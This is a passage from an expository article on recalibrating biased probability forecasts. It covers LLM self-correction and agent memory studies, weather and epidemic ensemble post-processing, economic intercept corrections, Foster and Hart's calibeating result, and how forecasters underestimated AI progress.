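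The clearest sign of a harmful correction came from gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It was already almost perfectly calibrated on the mathematics problems, with a calibration error of 1.1 points. The replay alone raised this to 4.9 points, too large a change to attribute to variation between runs. The model may have overcorrected and become too cautious. But it got 94% of the problems right, so claiming 99% every time would also produce a gap of that size, and the published figures don't show whether its confidence was too low or too high. Its Brier score hardly changed, and when the step-by-step instruction was added to the replay, its calibration error was 1.3 points.

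Fang and colleagues also varied the length of the game for two models on two benchmarks. Ten rounds gave a lower calibration error than 50 in three of the four tests, and 100 rounds sometimes gave a noticeably higher one. They conclude that even a short game reveals a stable habit. But chance moves the share of right answers in ten rounds by about 15 points, so ten rounds can't measure a bias accurately. A more likely explanation is that the models respond to being told they are overconfident but largely ignore by how much. Niu and Harvey found something similar in people, who corrected their inflation forecasts as much after two rounds of feedback as after ten.

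Showing a model an invented record, or a record from another model, would help test this explanation. If a false record lowered confidence just as much, the model would be following a hint rather than learning about itself. The study compared different game lengths and scoring rules but did not include a false record.

### Lessons from resolved forecasts

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses real forecasting questions on subjects such as sports, technology and finance, rather than quiz questions, whose answers already exist when the model gives its confidence. The system keeps written notes for each narrow type of question, such as app-store rankings. Some notes list the evidence that tends to matter, such as whether an app has recently been climbing the rankings. Others cover calibration, such as how confident to be when the evidence conflicts.

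When a new question arrives, the system finds the notes on that type of question, and the model reads them before searching for evidence and giving a probability. After the question resolves, the model analyses it again with the later evidence, compares this analysis with its original reasoning, and revises the notes. It makes two or three passes over each week's results, looking for lessons that recur and discarding those that fit only one event.

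Chang and colleagues compared this with four generic memory systems, which store past forecasts, written reflections or facts without sorting them by question type. They tested two models on two sets of forecasting questions over four weeks, always using notes from earlier weeks. The Brier scores here are on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model and question set | No memory | Four generic memories | ForecastCompass |
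|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.109 to 0.150 | 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.194 to 0.218 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 to 0.215 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 to 0.275 | 0.216 |

When Chang and colleagues resampled the questions to allow for chance, a generic memory clearly beat no memory in only one of eight comparisons. On Prophet Arena, all four generic memories made Gemini's calibration worse, with errors of 0.114 to 0.140 compared with 0.106 without memory. Giving a model its past results can therefore worsen its calibration if nobody has worked out what those results have in common.

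Much of ForecastCompass's advantage probably came from better knowledge of the subject, not from corrected confidence. For GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, the Brier score halved while calibration error fell by only a third. On FutureX, Chang and colleagues tested each type of note separately. The calibration notes lowered GPT-5-mini's Brier score from 0.241 to 0.207, and the evidence notes lowered it to 0.205. The evidence notes also reduced calibration error nearly as much as the calibration notes did. By contrast, Stone and Opel's art lecture taught students to recognise periods but left them as overconfident as before.

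Notes written by one of the two models also improved the other's forecasts. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the notes contain reusable knowledge, which seems right. The result also suggests that the notes do not mainly record one model's bias, since a correction for GPT-5-mini's overconfidence should help Gemini only if Gemini is overconfident in the same way.

Studying the same results more times can also make the system's later forecasts worse. In a test on FutureX, going from two passes over the first week's results to four improved the Brier score on that week's questions from 0.217 to 0.190, but worsened it on the next week's questions from 0.221 to 0.308, about as bad as having no memory. The extra passes evidently fitted the notes to chance features of the first week, the same mistake as moving Deming's funnel after each drop of the marble.

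Chang and colleagues used that next week to choose the number of passes and included its scores in the table's averages, which makes their method look slightly better than it is. Without that week, GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena still halves, from 0.157 to 0.078. The gain was smaller in six further weeks of FutureX questions, with a score of 0.196 compared with 0.227 for no memory. Both models are out of date, and a stronger one may already have much of the information in the notes.

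### Three weeks of ticket sales

An agent's memory can also store numbers. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel company Trip.com that forecasts daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. A statistical model makes a baseline forecast, and a language-model agent revises it using evidence such as holiday dates and past sales. When the actual sales figures arrive, the system compares them with the forecast and saves a lesson.

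In one test, the agent forecast three ordinary weeks in January 2026. For the second and third weeks, Liao and colleagues ran it both with and without the memory. The table gives the average daily error, in units the company rescaled to hide its real sales.

| Week starting | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 33.9 | – |
| 12 January | 172.0 | 176.2 |
| 19 January | 92.9 | 60.1 |

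Memory made the forecast slightly worse in the second week, but in the third week it reduced the error by about a third. Differences between columns show the effect of memory, while differences between rows mostly reflect how hard each week was to forecast.

The stored lessons explain both results fairly well. After the first week, the memory contained a multiplier of 1.025, because real sales had been 2.5% above the baseline. In the second week, they were 18% above it. Multiplying that week's baseline by 1.025 would have left the forecast about 175 units too low on average, which is almost exactly the agent's error with memory, so it seems to have applied the lesson as written. Without memory, it raised the baseline slightly more. By the third week, the memory also contained a multiplier of 1.181, and the agent had good reason to expect the baseline to be too low again.

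Three windows provide very little evidence. Only two of them compare memory with no memory, with opposite results. If memory had no effect, it would still win at least one of two comparisons three times out of four. Both weeks come from one route, and Liao and colleagues give a single figure for each, without reporting how much the agent varies from run to run. They also did not test the obvious formula, which multiplies the baseline by the average of the past ratios and needs no language model.

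The same paper shows how such a correction could fail. During the Spring Festival holiday in mid-February, the baseline averaged more than three times real sales, and a formula still applying January's upward multiplier would have made that forecast worse. An agent that knows the holiday dates can ignore the lesson from January when it does not apply. In a separate test, the agent used sales from the previous year's festival to cut the holiday forecast sharply.

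### When the stored lesson is wrong

A wrong lesson can spread to later forecasts and to the lessons drawn from them. Suppose a model misses an election result through bad luck but concludes that it paid too little attention to polls. It saves that lesson and relies heavily on polls in its next 20 forecasts. When it reviews those forecasts, it finds polls throughout the reasoning and may again conclude that polls are what matters. If it does, deleting the original lesson would no longer help, because the model has derived it again from forecasts that the lesson shaped.

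Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. To limit it, they propose saving only the raw record of the agent's actions and their outcomes. The agent can write itself guidance from that record before each task, but the system deletes the guidance afterwards.

They tested this with three open models on simulated household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. In the most direct comparison, the agents either kept their written guidance for later tasks or discarded it. The table shows the share of new tasks the agents completed.

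| Model and task | Kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding the guidance was better in all four cases, by a wide margin for Llama, the weaker model. This shows that storing lessons can hurt performance, but it does not prove that errors in old lessons were passed on to new ones, since the old guidance may have suited the new tasks badly. To look for evidence that errors were passed on, Wang and colleagues marked a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had used it. Lessons derived from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves in most of the settings examined. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association, since difficult tasks could make both the old lesson and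 the new one look bad.

These results may not carry over unchanged to forecasting. A household robot that heats an egg before picking it up fails every time, and the cause is visible in the record. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to something that didn't happen may have made no mistake, so a model is more likely to draw a false lesson from the record. But wrong advice about confidence should eventually show up in the outcomes, because a forecaster who lowers every probability too far will start to look underconfident.

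ForecastCompass keeps its lessons from week to week and still improves, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. The difference may be that it revises its lessons using evidence from after the event, which does not depend on the model's earlier reasoning. It also pools several forecasts before changing a lesson. Either way, a developer should save the original forecasts and outcomes along with the lessons, as with numerical corrections.

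### A record and a formula fitted to the same data

None of the experiments above compares showing a model its record with fitting a recalibration formula to that record. Fang and colleagues left formulas out because fitting one requires questions with known answers, and they wanted a method that needs none. But their game consists of 50 questions with known answers, and the replay includes all of them, so they could have fitted a formula to the same data.

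A rough calculation suggests how a simple formula would have compared with the model's own adjustment. In one LLaMA game, the model's average confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 65%. Subtracting about 0.97 on the log-odds scale turns 83% into 65%. The same subtraction would have lowered the model's 96% confidence on mathematics problems to 90%, and the replay alone lowered it to about 89%. Neither adjustment would have helped much, because the model got only 13% of those problems right. The calculation covers one model on one benchmark and uses average confidence in place of individual answers, so it can't settle which method is better.

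The closest thing to a combined system is FASE, a forecasting agent that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested on 29 numerical datasets in *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning*. It chooses among six forecasting programs. Before each choice, it receives ten similar past cases with each program's errors, and a ranking of the programs from a small neural network trained on the accumulated results. Its average absolute error was 9.1% lower than the best single program's. It did no better than that program on a score for the whole range of possible outcomes, perhaps because the network ranked the programs only by the accuracy of their central forecasts. FASE shows that a record and a fitted rule can work together, but because it selects a program and does not correct a probability, it doesn't show which of them would remove more bias from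 a probability forecast.

A direct test would not be difficult to run:

- Collect several hundred forecasts from one model without any feedback, wait for the questions to resolve, and fit Platt scaling to the results.
- Ask the same model a new set of questions, once with nothing added to the prompt, once with its own record and once with another model's record.
- Apply the formula to the forecasts that the model made without a record, and compare them with the forecasts it made after seeing its own.
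- Apply the formula to the forecasts made with the record too, to see whether the two corrections together overshoot.
- Take some of the new questions from the same sources as the old ones and the rest from different sources.

Showing a model another model's record would test whether it responds to its own bias or to any reminder that forecasters make mistakes. Asking each question several times would also help, because a single run contains random error that a recalibration formula can magnify.

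The new set would have to be large, because detecting a Brier-score advantage of 0.01 takes several hundred questions and detecting one of 0.005 takes about four times as many. We expect the formula to do best on questions from the same sources, because a steady bias carries over to them and the formula always corrects by the same rule. Showing the model its record might work better on the other questions if the model can judge which of its past errors are relevant, but generic memories worsened Gemini's calibration, which gives some reason to doubt that it can.

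## Corrections refitted over time when conditions change

Most researchers who test recalibration formulas fit them once. A formula can then go out of date, as the slope of √3 may have done between o3 and GPT-5.1. A service that publishes daily or weekly forecasts can refit its correction as new outcomes arrive, but it has to choose how much past data to use.

The fairest way to test that choice is to go through the forecasts from oldest to newest and correct each one using only the outcomes known when it was made.

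### Weather forecasts corrected every day

A weather service runs a computer simulation of the atmosphere many times with slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and its spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. The runs have systematic errors. They may all be too cold for a town in a valley that the simulation doesn't represent, and they usually resemble each other too closely. Statistical post-processing corrects these errors with a formula fitted to past forecasts and observations.

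A common formula for correcting temperature forecasts produces a bell curve with a mean of a + b × (average of the runs) and a variance of c + d × (variance of the runs), where a, b, c and d are fitted numbers. Suppose the runs average 10°C with a variance of 1, and fitting to past errors gives a = 1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 1. The corrected forecast then has a mean of 11°C and a variance of 3, so it is a degree warmer and much less certain.

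Meteorologists have often refitted these numbers every day on a rolling window of the most recent days. *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018) gives 20 to 40 days as the most common length. More recently, *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) trained a separate neural network for each day of 2018 on the previous 40 days, and used a smaller network than usual because so little data could easily lead to overfitting.

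The best window length depends on what the service is forecasting and how far ahead. In the 2018 study, it was 40 days for temperatures one day ahead, 60 for two days, 100 for five days and 200 for ten days. Chance errors are larger in longer-range forecasts, so estimating a bias takes more days of data, as the window-length formula implies. Rain forecasts need even longer windows because many days are dry and heavy rain is rare. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) found that about 720 days was close to the best length at every station it examined. Using only days from the same season would have been better in principle, but the loss of data outweighed the benefit.

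Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared the short rolling window with three alternatives, two of which draw on several years of data, using temperature forecasts for central Europe. One alternative adds days from the same time of year in earlier years to the most recent days. The longer histories produced better forecasts, usually even when the weather service had changed its simulation partway through, because steadier estimates improved the forecasts more than quick adaptation did. *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) relied on this result when it trained its corrections on all of 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 2016.

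Old errors may be unusually useful in weather forecasting, since a simulation that is too cold in March will probably be too cold next March as well. They are less useful to a political forecaster, whose questions do not recur every year. *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics (EMOS)* (2021) compromises by using both old and recent data. It corrects wind forecasts with a formula trained on at least a year of data, then corrects the result again with a formula refitted on the latest 40 days.

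A new version of the simulation is like a new forecaster, and it may not make the same errors as the old one. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020) describes the ideal remedy as running the new version on past dates and fitting the correction to these "reforecasts". This gives the service a long record of errors for a version that has been in use for only a few days. Without reforecasts, a rolling window eventually fills with the new version's errors, but the corrected forecasts often get worse for a while first.

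Conditions sometimes change too fast for a correction fitted over any normal window. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) corrected forecasts of electricity load with formulas that discount old errors at different rates. During a lockdown, the best formula discounted them much faster than the best one at other times. Because nobody can know in advance when a lockdown will start, the method runs several formulas at once and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It had a lower error than the comparable adaptive methods in each of the four periods reported.

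### Influenza seasons

Influenza also returns every year, but each season adds only one epidemic to the record. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, corrected 27 computer forecasters of US influenza over nine seasons. Each gave probabilities for quantities such as the share of doctor's visits that would involve flu-like illness one to four weeks later.

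Their method records where each outcome fell within the forecast. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance that the share would be at most 3.2%, and it turned out to be 3.2%, the outcome's position is 90%. A calibrated forecaster's outcomes have positions spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If only 5% of past outcomes fell in the top tenth, the correction halves the probability in the top tenth of each new forecast and raises it elsewhere.

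A single correction for the whole season would work badly because many forecasters expect too little change from week to week, so their forecasts are too low while the epidemic grows and too high once it shrinks. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected each forecast using forecasts made within three weeks of the same calendar date in other seasons, pooled over 11 locations. They then blended a flexible correction, a simple one and no correction at all, weighting each according to how well it had worked. Including the uncorrected forecast has a similar effect to correcting only part of the measured error.

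For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the blend made almost every forecaster more accurate. On average, it improved accuracy about as much as shortening the forecast horizon by one week. The simple correction helped with two seasons of training data, or about 150 past outcomes, while the flexible one needed four seasons.

The correction was less reliable for questions about the whole season, such as when the epidemic would peak, where it helped about three quarters of the forecasters. By the end of a season, everyone knows when the peak was, so forecasters rightly give the correct answer a probability of nearly 100%. In the record this looks like underconfidence, because the outcome always falls in the middle of a very narrow forecast. A correction trained on such weeks makes forecasts from before the peak too confident.

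The test was easier than real forecasting in two ways. First, Rumack and colleagues used later seasons, up to 2018–19, to help correct a forecast from 2012. Second, each forecaster had produced its forecasts for all nine seasons retrospectively with one unchanged method, much like a weather service's reforecasts, so its method could not drift. Rumack and colleagues warn that if a forecaster's errors change unnoticed, the "corrections" could make both calibration and accuracy worse.

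### Trusting the teams with the best recent record

Forecasters had no earlier COVID-19 seasons to learn from. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many research teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) based its official forecasts on the result. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested two ways of combining them. The untrained method took the median and counted every team equally. The trained method picked the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and gave the better ones more weight. The trained method corrects the combination for the teams' past errors but doesn't adjust any team's own probabilities.

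In tests up to April 2021, the trained method was better for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then fixed its settings and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. It was still better for deaths, but worse for cases.

Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so good teams could see changes in deaths coming, and the same few teams kept forecasting them well. How well teams forecast cases depended on the phase of the epidemic. In July 2021, only one model predicted rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave began to fade, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. The trained method had started giving that model more weight just as its performance collapsed. Much the same happened with a different model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

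Ray and colleagues found that limiting any one team's weight would have prevented much of the damage. The best limits for case forecasts were 20% to 30%, and the Hub adopted 30% in January 2022. They tested the limits on past forecasts, so the measured gain benefits from hindsight. In Europe, the trained method was worse than the median for cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues suspect this happened because about half of the European teams covered only a few countries, which left some countries with very few of the top ten teams.

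The CDC later tried the idea on influenza hospital admissions. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, trained weights on the previous two, four or six weeks and compared the results with the untrained median over three seasons. The table shows national error scores relative to the untrained median, so scores below 1 are better.

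| How combined, and weeks of training | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained method beat the untrained median, but no single method did so in all three. The weighted median with six weeks of training was the most successful method over the first two seasons, but it did worse than the untrained median in the third. The third season had several peaks and rapid changes, which may be why shorter training windows did better. Nobody knew this would happen in November 2024, and Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the untrained median for now.

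Trained weights have worked for influenza when the record was longer. In *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (2019), research teams tested performance-based weights on seven past seasons and one live season, and the CDC then adopted the method for 2018–19. Those researchers could compare the same forecasting systems over many seasons. The teams in the newer study changed their models from year to year, so the weights had to be trained from scratch each autumn.

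### A bias in inflation forecasts that went away

Health agencies sometimes revise their case counts, so Ray and colleagues trained their weights only on the figures available at the time. A method trained on the revised figures would have had an unfair advantage. Economists face the same problem because statistical agencies can revise inflation and growth figures years after first publishing them. A forecaster's error then depends on which version is treated as the truth.

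Studies from around 1980 concluded that survey forecasts of US inflation were biased. In *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (2010), the economist Dean Croushore repeated the tests over a longer period, using the figures that forecasters had at the time, and did not find a bias. The earlier result mostly reflected unusual events that surprised forecasters, above all the high inflation of the 1970s.

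He also asked what would have happened if someone had corrected the surveys based on the earlier studies. The errors would have grown substantially, because forecasts had been too low during the 1970s and the correction would have raised them just before inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s. The evidence for the bias was far weaker than the number of forecasts suggested, because they all came from one inflationary episode.

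### Intercept corrections after a sudden shift

Some biases do appear suddenly and persist. The econometrician David Hendry, often working with Michael Clements, studied economic models whose forecasts go wrong after a shift, such as a change in tax policy or an oil shock that permanently raises the average level of a variable. The model still assumes the old average, so it errs in the same direction every time. An intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. (The intercept is the constant term in the model's equation.)

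Suppose a model forecasts unemployment with a chance error that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and then unemployment shifts up by 2 points for good. The first forecast after the shift misses by about 2 points, and no correction based on past errors can prevent that. The expected squared errors of the next forecast are:

| Correction | If the shift is permanent | If there was no shift |
|---|---|---|
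| None | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| Add the last error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Add the average of the last four errors | 2.56 | 0.31 |

Correcting the next forecast by the full last error is the same rule that doubled the variance in Deming's funnel experiment, where there was no bias to correct. When a shift in conditions has created a bias, the rule lowers the mean squared error if the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the chance error. Averaging the last four errors is usually safer, but right after a shift three of them come from the old conditions, so the average removes only a quarter of the new bias.

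The correction fails if the shock was temporary. If unemployment jumped by 2 points because of a one-month strike and then fell back, adding the last error would make the next forecast about 2 points too high, with an expected squared error of 4.5 instead of 0.25 without the correction. One month's data aren't enough to tell a strike from a permanent change, but a forecaster who reads the news often can. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should correct by half the error. The forecast will then be off by about 1 point either way, for an average squared bias of 1, compared with 2 for a full correction or none.

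### Eighty-eight weeks of the Nasdaq

Two papers from 2026 refit recalibration maps in date order on markets and events. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (Zając and Dyrek, 2026) uses Jev as its forecaster, a model that reads text or data and returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. For every Friday from January 2025 on, Zając and Dyrek gave Jev the week's most widely published headlines and asked whether the Nasdaq-100, an index of large US-listed companies, would be lower four weeks later.

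Jev's average forecast of a fall was 48%, but the index fell in only 38% of the four-week periods. Zając and Dyrek tried correcting the forecasts with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, starting once 26 outcomes were known and refitting as more arrived. With either correction, the forecasts were worse than stating how often the index had fallen since 1990. Because the periods overlap, 26 weekly outcomes contain about as much information as six or seven independent ones, which is far too few to estimate a slope and a constant.

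Their alternative, a prior shift, moves all of Jev's forecasts by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that their average matches the long-run frequency of declines, about 36.5%. It does not use Jev's outcomes. With an average forecast of 48%, the shift is about −0.47, which turns a forecast of 54% into 42% and one of 45% into 34%.

| Forecast, with headlines | Brier score | Calibration error |
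|---|---|---|
| Jev, uncorrected | 0.247 | 0.101 |
| Jev with the prior shift | 0.236 | 0.015 |
| Long-run frequency of declines | 0.235 | 0.010 |

The shift worked because decades of share prices gave a much better estimate of the base rate than a few dozen forecasts could. It did not give Jev any skill. The uncorrected forecasts ranged only from 45% to 54%, and the corrected ones were no better than stating the long-run frequency every week. Zając and Dyrek calculated that an investor who bet on the uncorrected probabilities would have stayed almost entirely out of shares and earned 3.1% a year, compared with 14.5% after the shift and 15.3% from holding the index.

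The prior shift depends on the old base rate still being right. In this test it nearly was, since the index fell in 37.5% of periods, compared with 36.5% historically. But the shift forces the average forecast back to the historical frequency, so in a long bear market it would have made the forecast probability of a fall too low and erased any correct signal that the whole period was unusually risky.

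A weather service could have solved the shortage of data with reforecasts. Zając and Dyrek could not, because Jev's answers about earlier weeks would have reflected some knowledge of the outcomes, and a map fitted to them would not have suited real forecasts. They tested for this knowledge by showing Jev pairs of statements about market events, one true and one false. For events in 2022, its average probability for the true statement was 88 points higher than for the false one. For events in January 2025, the average for the true statement was no longer higher.

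### Borrowing from other questions

The other paper, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026), deals with groups of questions that have short records. Each of its 4,974 questions already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The researchers combined that forecast with forecasts from four language models. Their method learns from resolved questions how much weight to give each forecast, and the weights can differ among nine sources of questions, such as the prediction market Polymarket or a database of US economic statistics.

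Tiwari and colleagues estimate one set of weights from all questions and another from each source's own questions, then mix the two. A source's own weights are useful when its existing forecast is unusually good or bad, but weights estimated from a few dozen questions are mostly noise. Wikipedia supplied only 61 questions, compared with 1,904 from Polymarket. The share given to the source's own weights is n/(n + 50), where n is the number of its questions that have resolved so far.

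| Resolved questions from the source | Share of the source's own weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 25 | 33% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 1,900 | 97% |

Suppose the general fit gives the language models a combined weight of 20%, while the 25 resolved questions from one source suggest 50%. The method uses 30%, a third of the way from 20% to 50%.

The rule has the same form as the best fraction of a past error to correct, b²/(b² + s²/n), or equivalently n/(n + s²/b²). The constant 50 replaces s²/b², the ratio of noise to real differences. For forecasts near 80%, where s² is 0.16, a constant of 50 would be right if the groups' biases typically differed from the general bias by about 6 points. Tiwari and colleagues set the constant in advance.

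Each forecast uses only questions that had resolved before its date. The method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved, and applies isotonic regression to the combined forecast only after 150 combined forecasts have been scored. Zając and Dyrek's maps started with 26.

The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0732, which is 3.35% better than the 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after Platt scaling, although the best language model on its own was 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Using only the general weights gave 0.0743, so nearly half of the improvement came from letting the weights differ by source. The gain on Polymarket was close to zero.

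The researchers set aside 1,173 questions from after 25 February 2026 for a final check. The gain was about the same size (0.0023), but its confidence interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero, so the method could have stopped helping. The language models also made their forecasts after the events had happened, though they should not have known the outcomes.

The rule adjusts for short records but not for old ones. The number n counts every resolved question from a source, regardless of age, and the estimate for a source with 1,900 questions depends almost entirely on that source's own history. If the people trading on a market changed, the weights would take a long time to adjust. Counting only recent questions would let the share given to a source's own history fall again, but it would make the estimates noisier.

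### Seeing trends in noise

People also adjust their forecasts informally as each result arrives. In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026), Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo tested whether people react too strongly to the latest result even when they know exactly how the results are produced.

The researchers asked 124 students in Osaka to forecast a series of numbers over 40 rounds, with more pay for smaller errors. A simple formula generated the numbers, with a long-run average of 75 and a random shock to each number with a standard deviation of 3. For half of the students, each number was independent of the previous ones, so the best forecast of the next one was always 75. For the other half, the persistence was 0.6, so a number 10 above the average was followed by one 6 above it on average. The researchers told the students the formula and its values, kept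 it on the screen, and checked that they understood it. Half of each group also received a noisy private hint about the current number before forecasting it.

The researchers then compared each student's forecast for the next round with their forecast for the current one to work out how much persistence the forecasts implied.

| | True persistence 0 | True persistence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by forecasts, without hints | 0.64 | 0.76 |
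| Implied by forecasts, with hints | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Students who should have ignored the latest number behaved as if more than half of any deviation from the average would last. When students in the group with no persistence and no hints raised a forecast by 1 point, the number came out, on average, about 0.7 points below the new forecast. The overestimates were much smaller when the numbers were persistent, and the overestimate with hints (0.68) could be due to chance.

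The students' mistake was like moving Deming's funnel after every drop despite being told that it was already over the target. A forecaster with this habit would treat one bad month as a lasting change in her bias and correct for too much of it. However, the rule never changed during the experiment, so these results don't show how the students would have coped with a real shift. Someone who expects every deviation to last will adapt quickly when one does, as an intercept correction does.

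When students got private hints, nearly all of them overreacted, but their median forecast moved too little. Each hint contained its own random error, and these errors largely cancelled out in the median, so the median deserved more confidence than any single forecast. A manager who dampened the median because nearly everyone overreacted would make it less accurate.

### Calibeating

All of the corrections above can fail if conditions change in certain ways. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) proved that one simple refitted correction has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events, even one chosen by an opponent who wants the correction to fail.

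The rule replaces each forecast with the past frequency of the event on days when the forecaster gave that same forecast. If she says 70%, and it rained on 40% of the earlier days when she said 70%, the corrected forecast is 40%. Each new outcome updates the frequency for the forecast she gave that day. The first time she uses a probability, there is no history, so the rule can use any number.

Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, the corrected forecasts have a lower Brier score than the forecaster's own, by at least the miscalibration part of her score. They call this "calibeating". The rule keeps her discrimination because it only changes the number attached to each group of days. The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, but a more complicated version of the rule, which chooses some forecasts at random, produces forecasts that are calibrated and also calibeat hers.

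The proof compares the rule with an ideal correction made in hindsight, which would replace every 70% with the final frequency for that group. The rule has to use the frequency so far, which adds exactly 1/i of the squared error on the ith day in a group. Since a squared error is at most 1, the total added error over n days in the group is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. The average added error per day therefore shrinks towards zero. The frequency so far also moves by 1/i of the latest miss, so the rule is Grubbs's harmonic rule applied separately to each group.

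The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. If a forecaster uses k different probabilities, the average extra loss after t forecasts is at most (k/t) × (ln(t/k) + 1). For the invented forecaster, with 5 probabilities and 100 forecasts, this is 0.20, while perfect calibration would improve her score by only 0.0055. The maximum loss would fall below that improvement only after about 7,600 forecasts. The typical loss is smaller than the maximum but still too large for her. If her observed frequencies were the true ones, applying the rule from her first forecast onwards would give her an expected Brier score of about 0.22, compared with 0.1935 for her original forecasts. Starting from her own probabilities and moving towards the observed frequencies by a fraction such as n/(n + 50) would reduce the early losses and keep the long-run guarantee.

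The rule works with any grouping, so a weather service could group days by both forecast and simulation version. The correction would then start over after every upgrade. But four versions would mean four times as many groups, so the service would need about 30,000 forecasts instead of 7,600 for the maximum loss to fall as far.

Even after thousands of forecasts, the guarantee does little to ensure accuracy in any particular month. Suppose it has rained on 400 of the 1,000 days when a forecaster said 70%, and then the climate shifts so that it rains on 90% of such days. Over the next 30 such days, the rule will forecast only 40% to 42%. Its expected Brier score will be about 0.33, while the forecaster's uncorrected 70% would score 0.13. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the rule's average score over the whole record, relative to that of the best single replacement for 70%,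 and 30 bad days raise the rule's average over 1,030 days by only about 0.003.

Calibration itself is an even weaker guarantee. Foster and Hart cite an earlier proof that a forecaster can be sure of being calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the weather. In their example, it rains every other day, and someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but can't tell you whether it will rain tomorrow.

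## A live case: forecasters of AI progress who had been too slow

Foster and Hart's rule needs thousands of resolved forecasts. People who forecast AI progress have at most a few dozen each, nearly all about the same technology. In 2026 many of them found that they had underestimated progress, and some have since changed their forecasts by years.

### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

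Todd had made some of these forecasts himself as a member of LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters, according to LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
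| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

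Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters on both benchmarks and still greatly underestimated it. The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off" because OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. He and most other forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

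Earlier forecasts had the same bias. *Futures of Intelligence February 2026 Vol. IV* (2026) cites a retrospective analysis of benchmark results from 2022 to 2025 showing that both experts and superforecasters had systematically underestimated progress.

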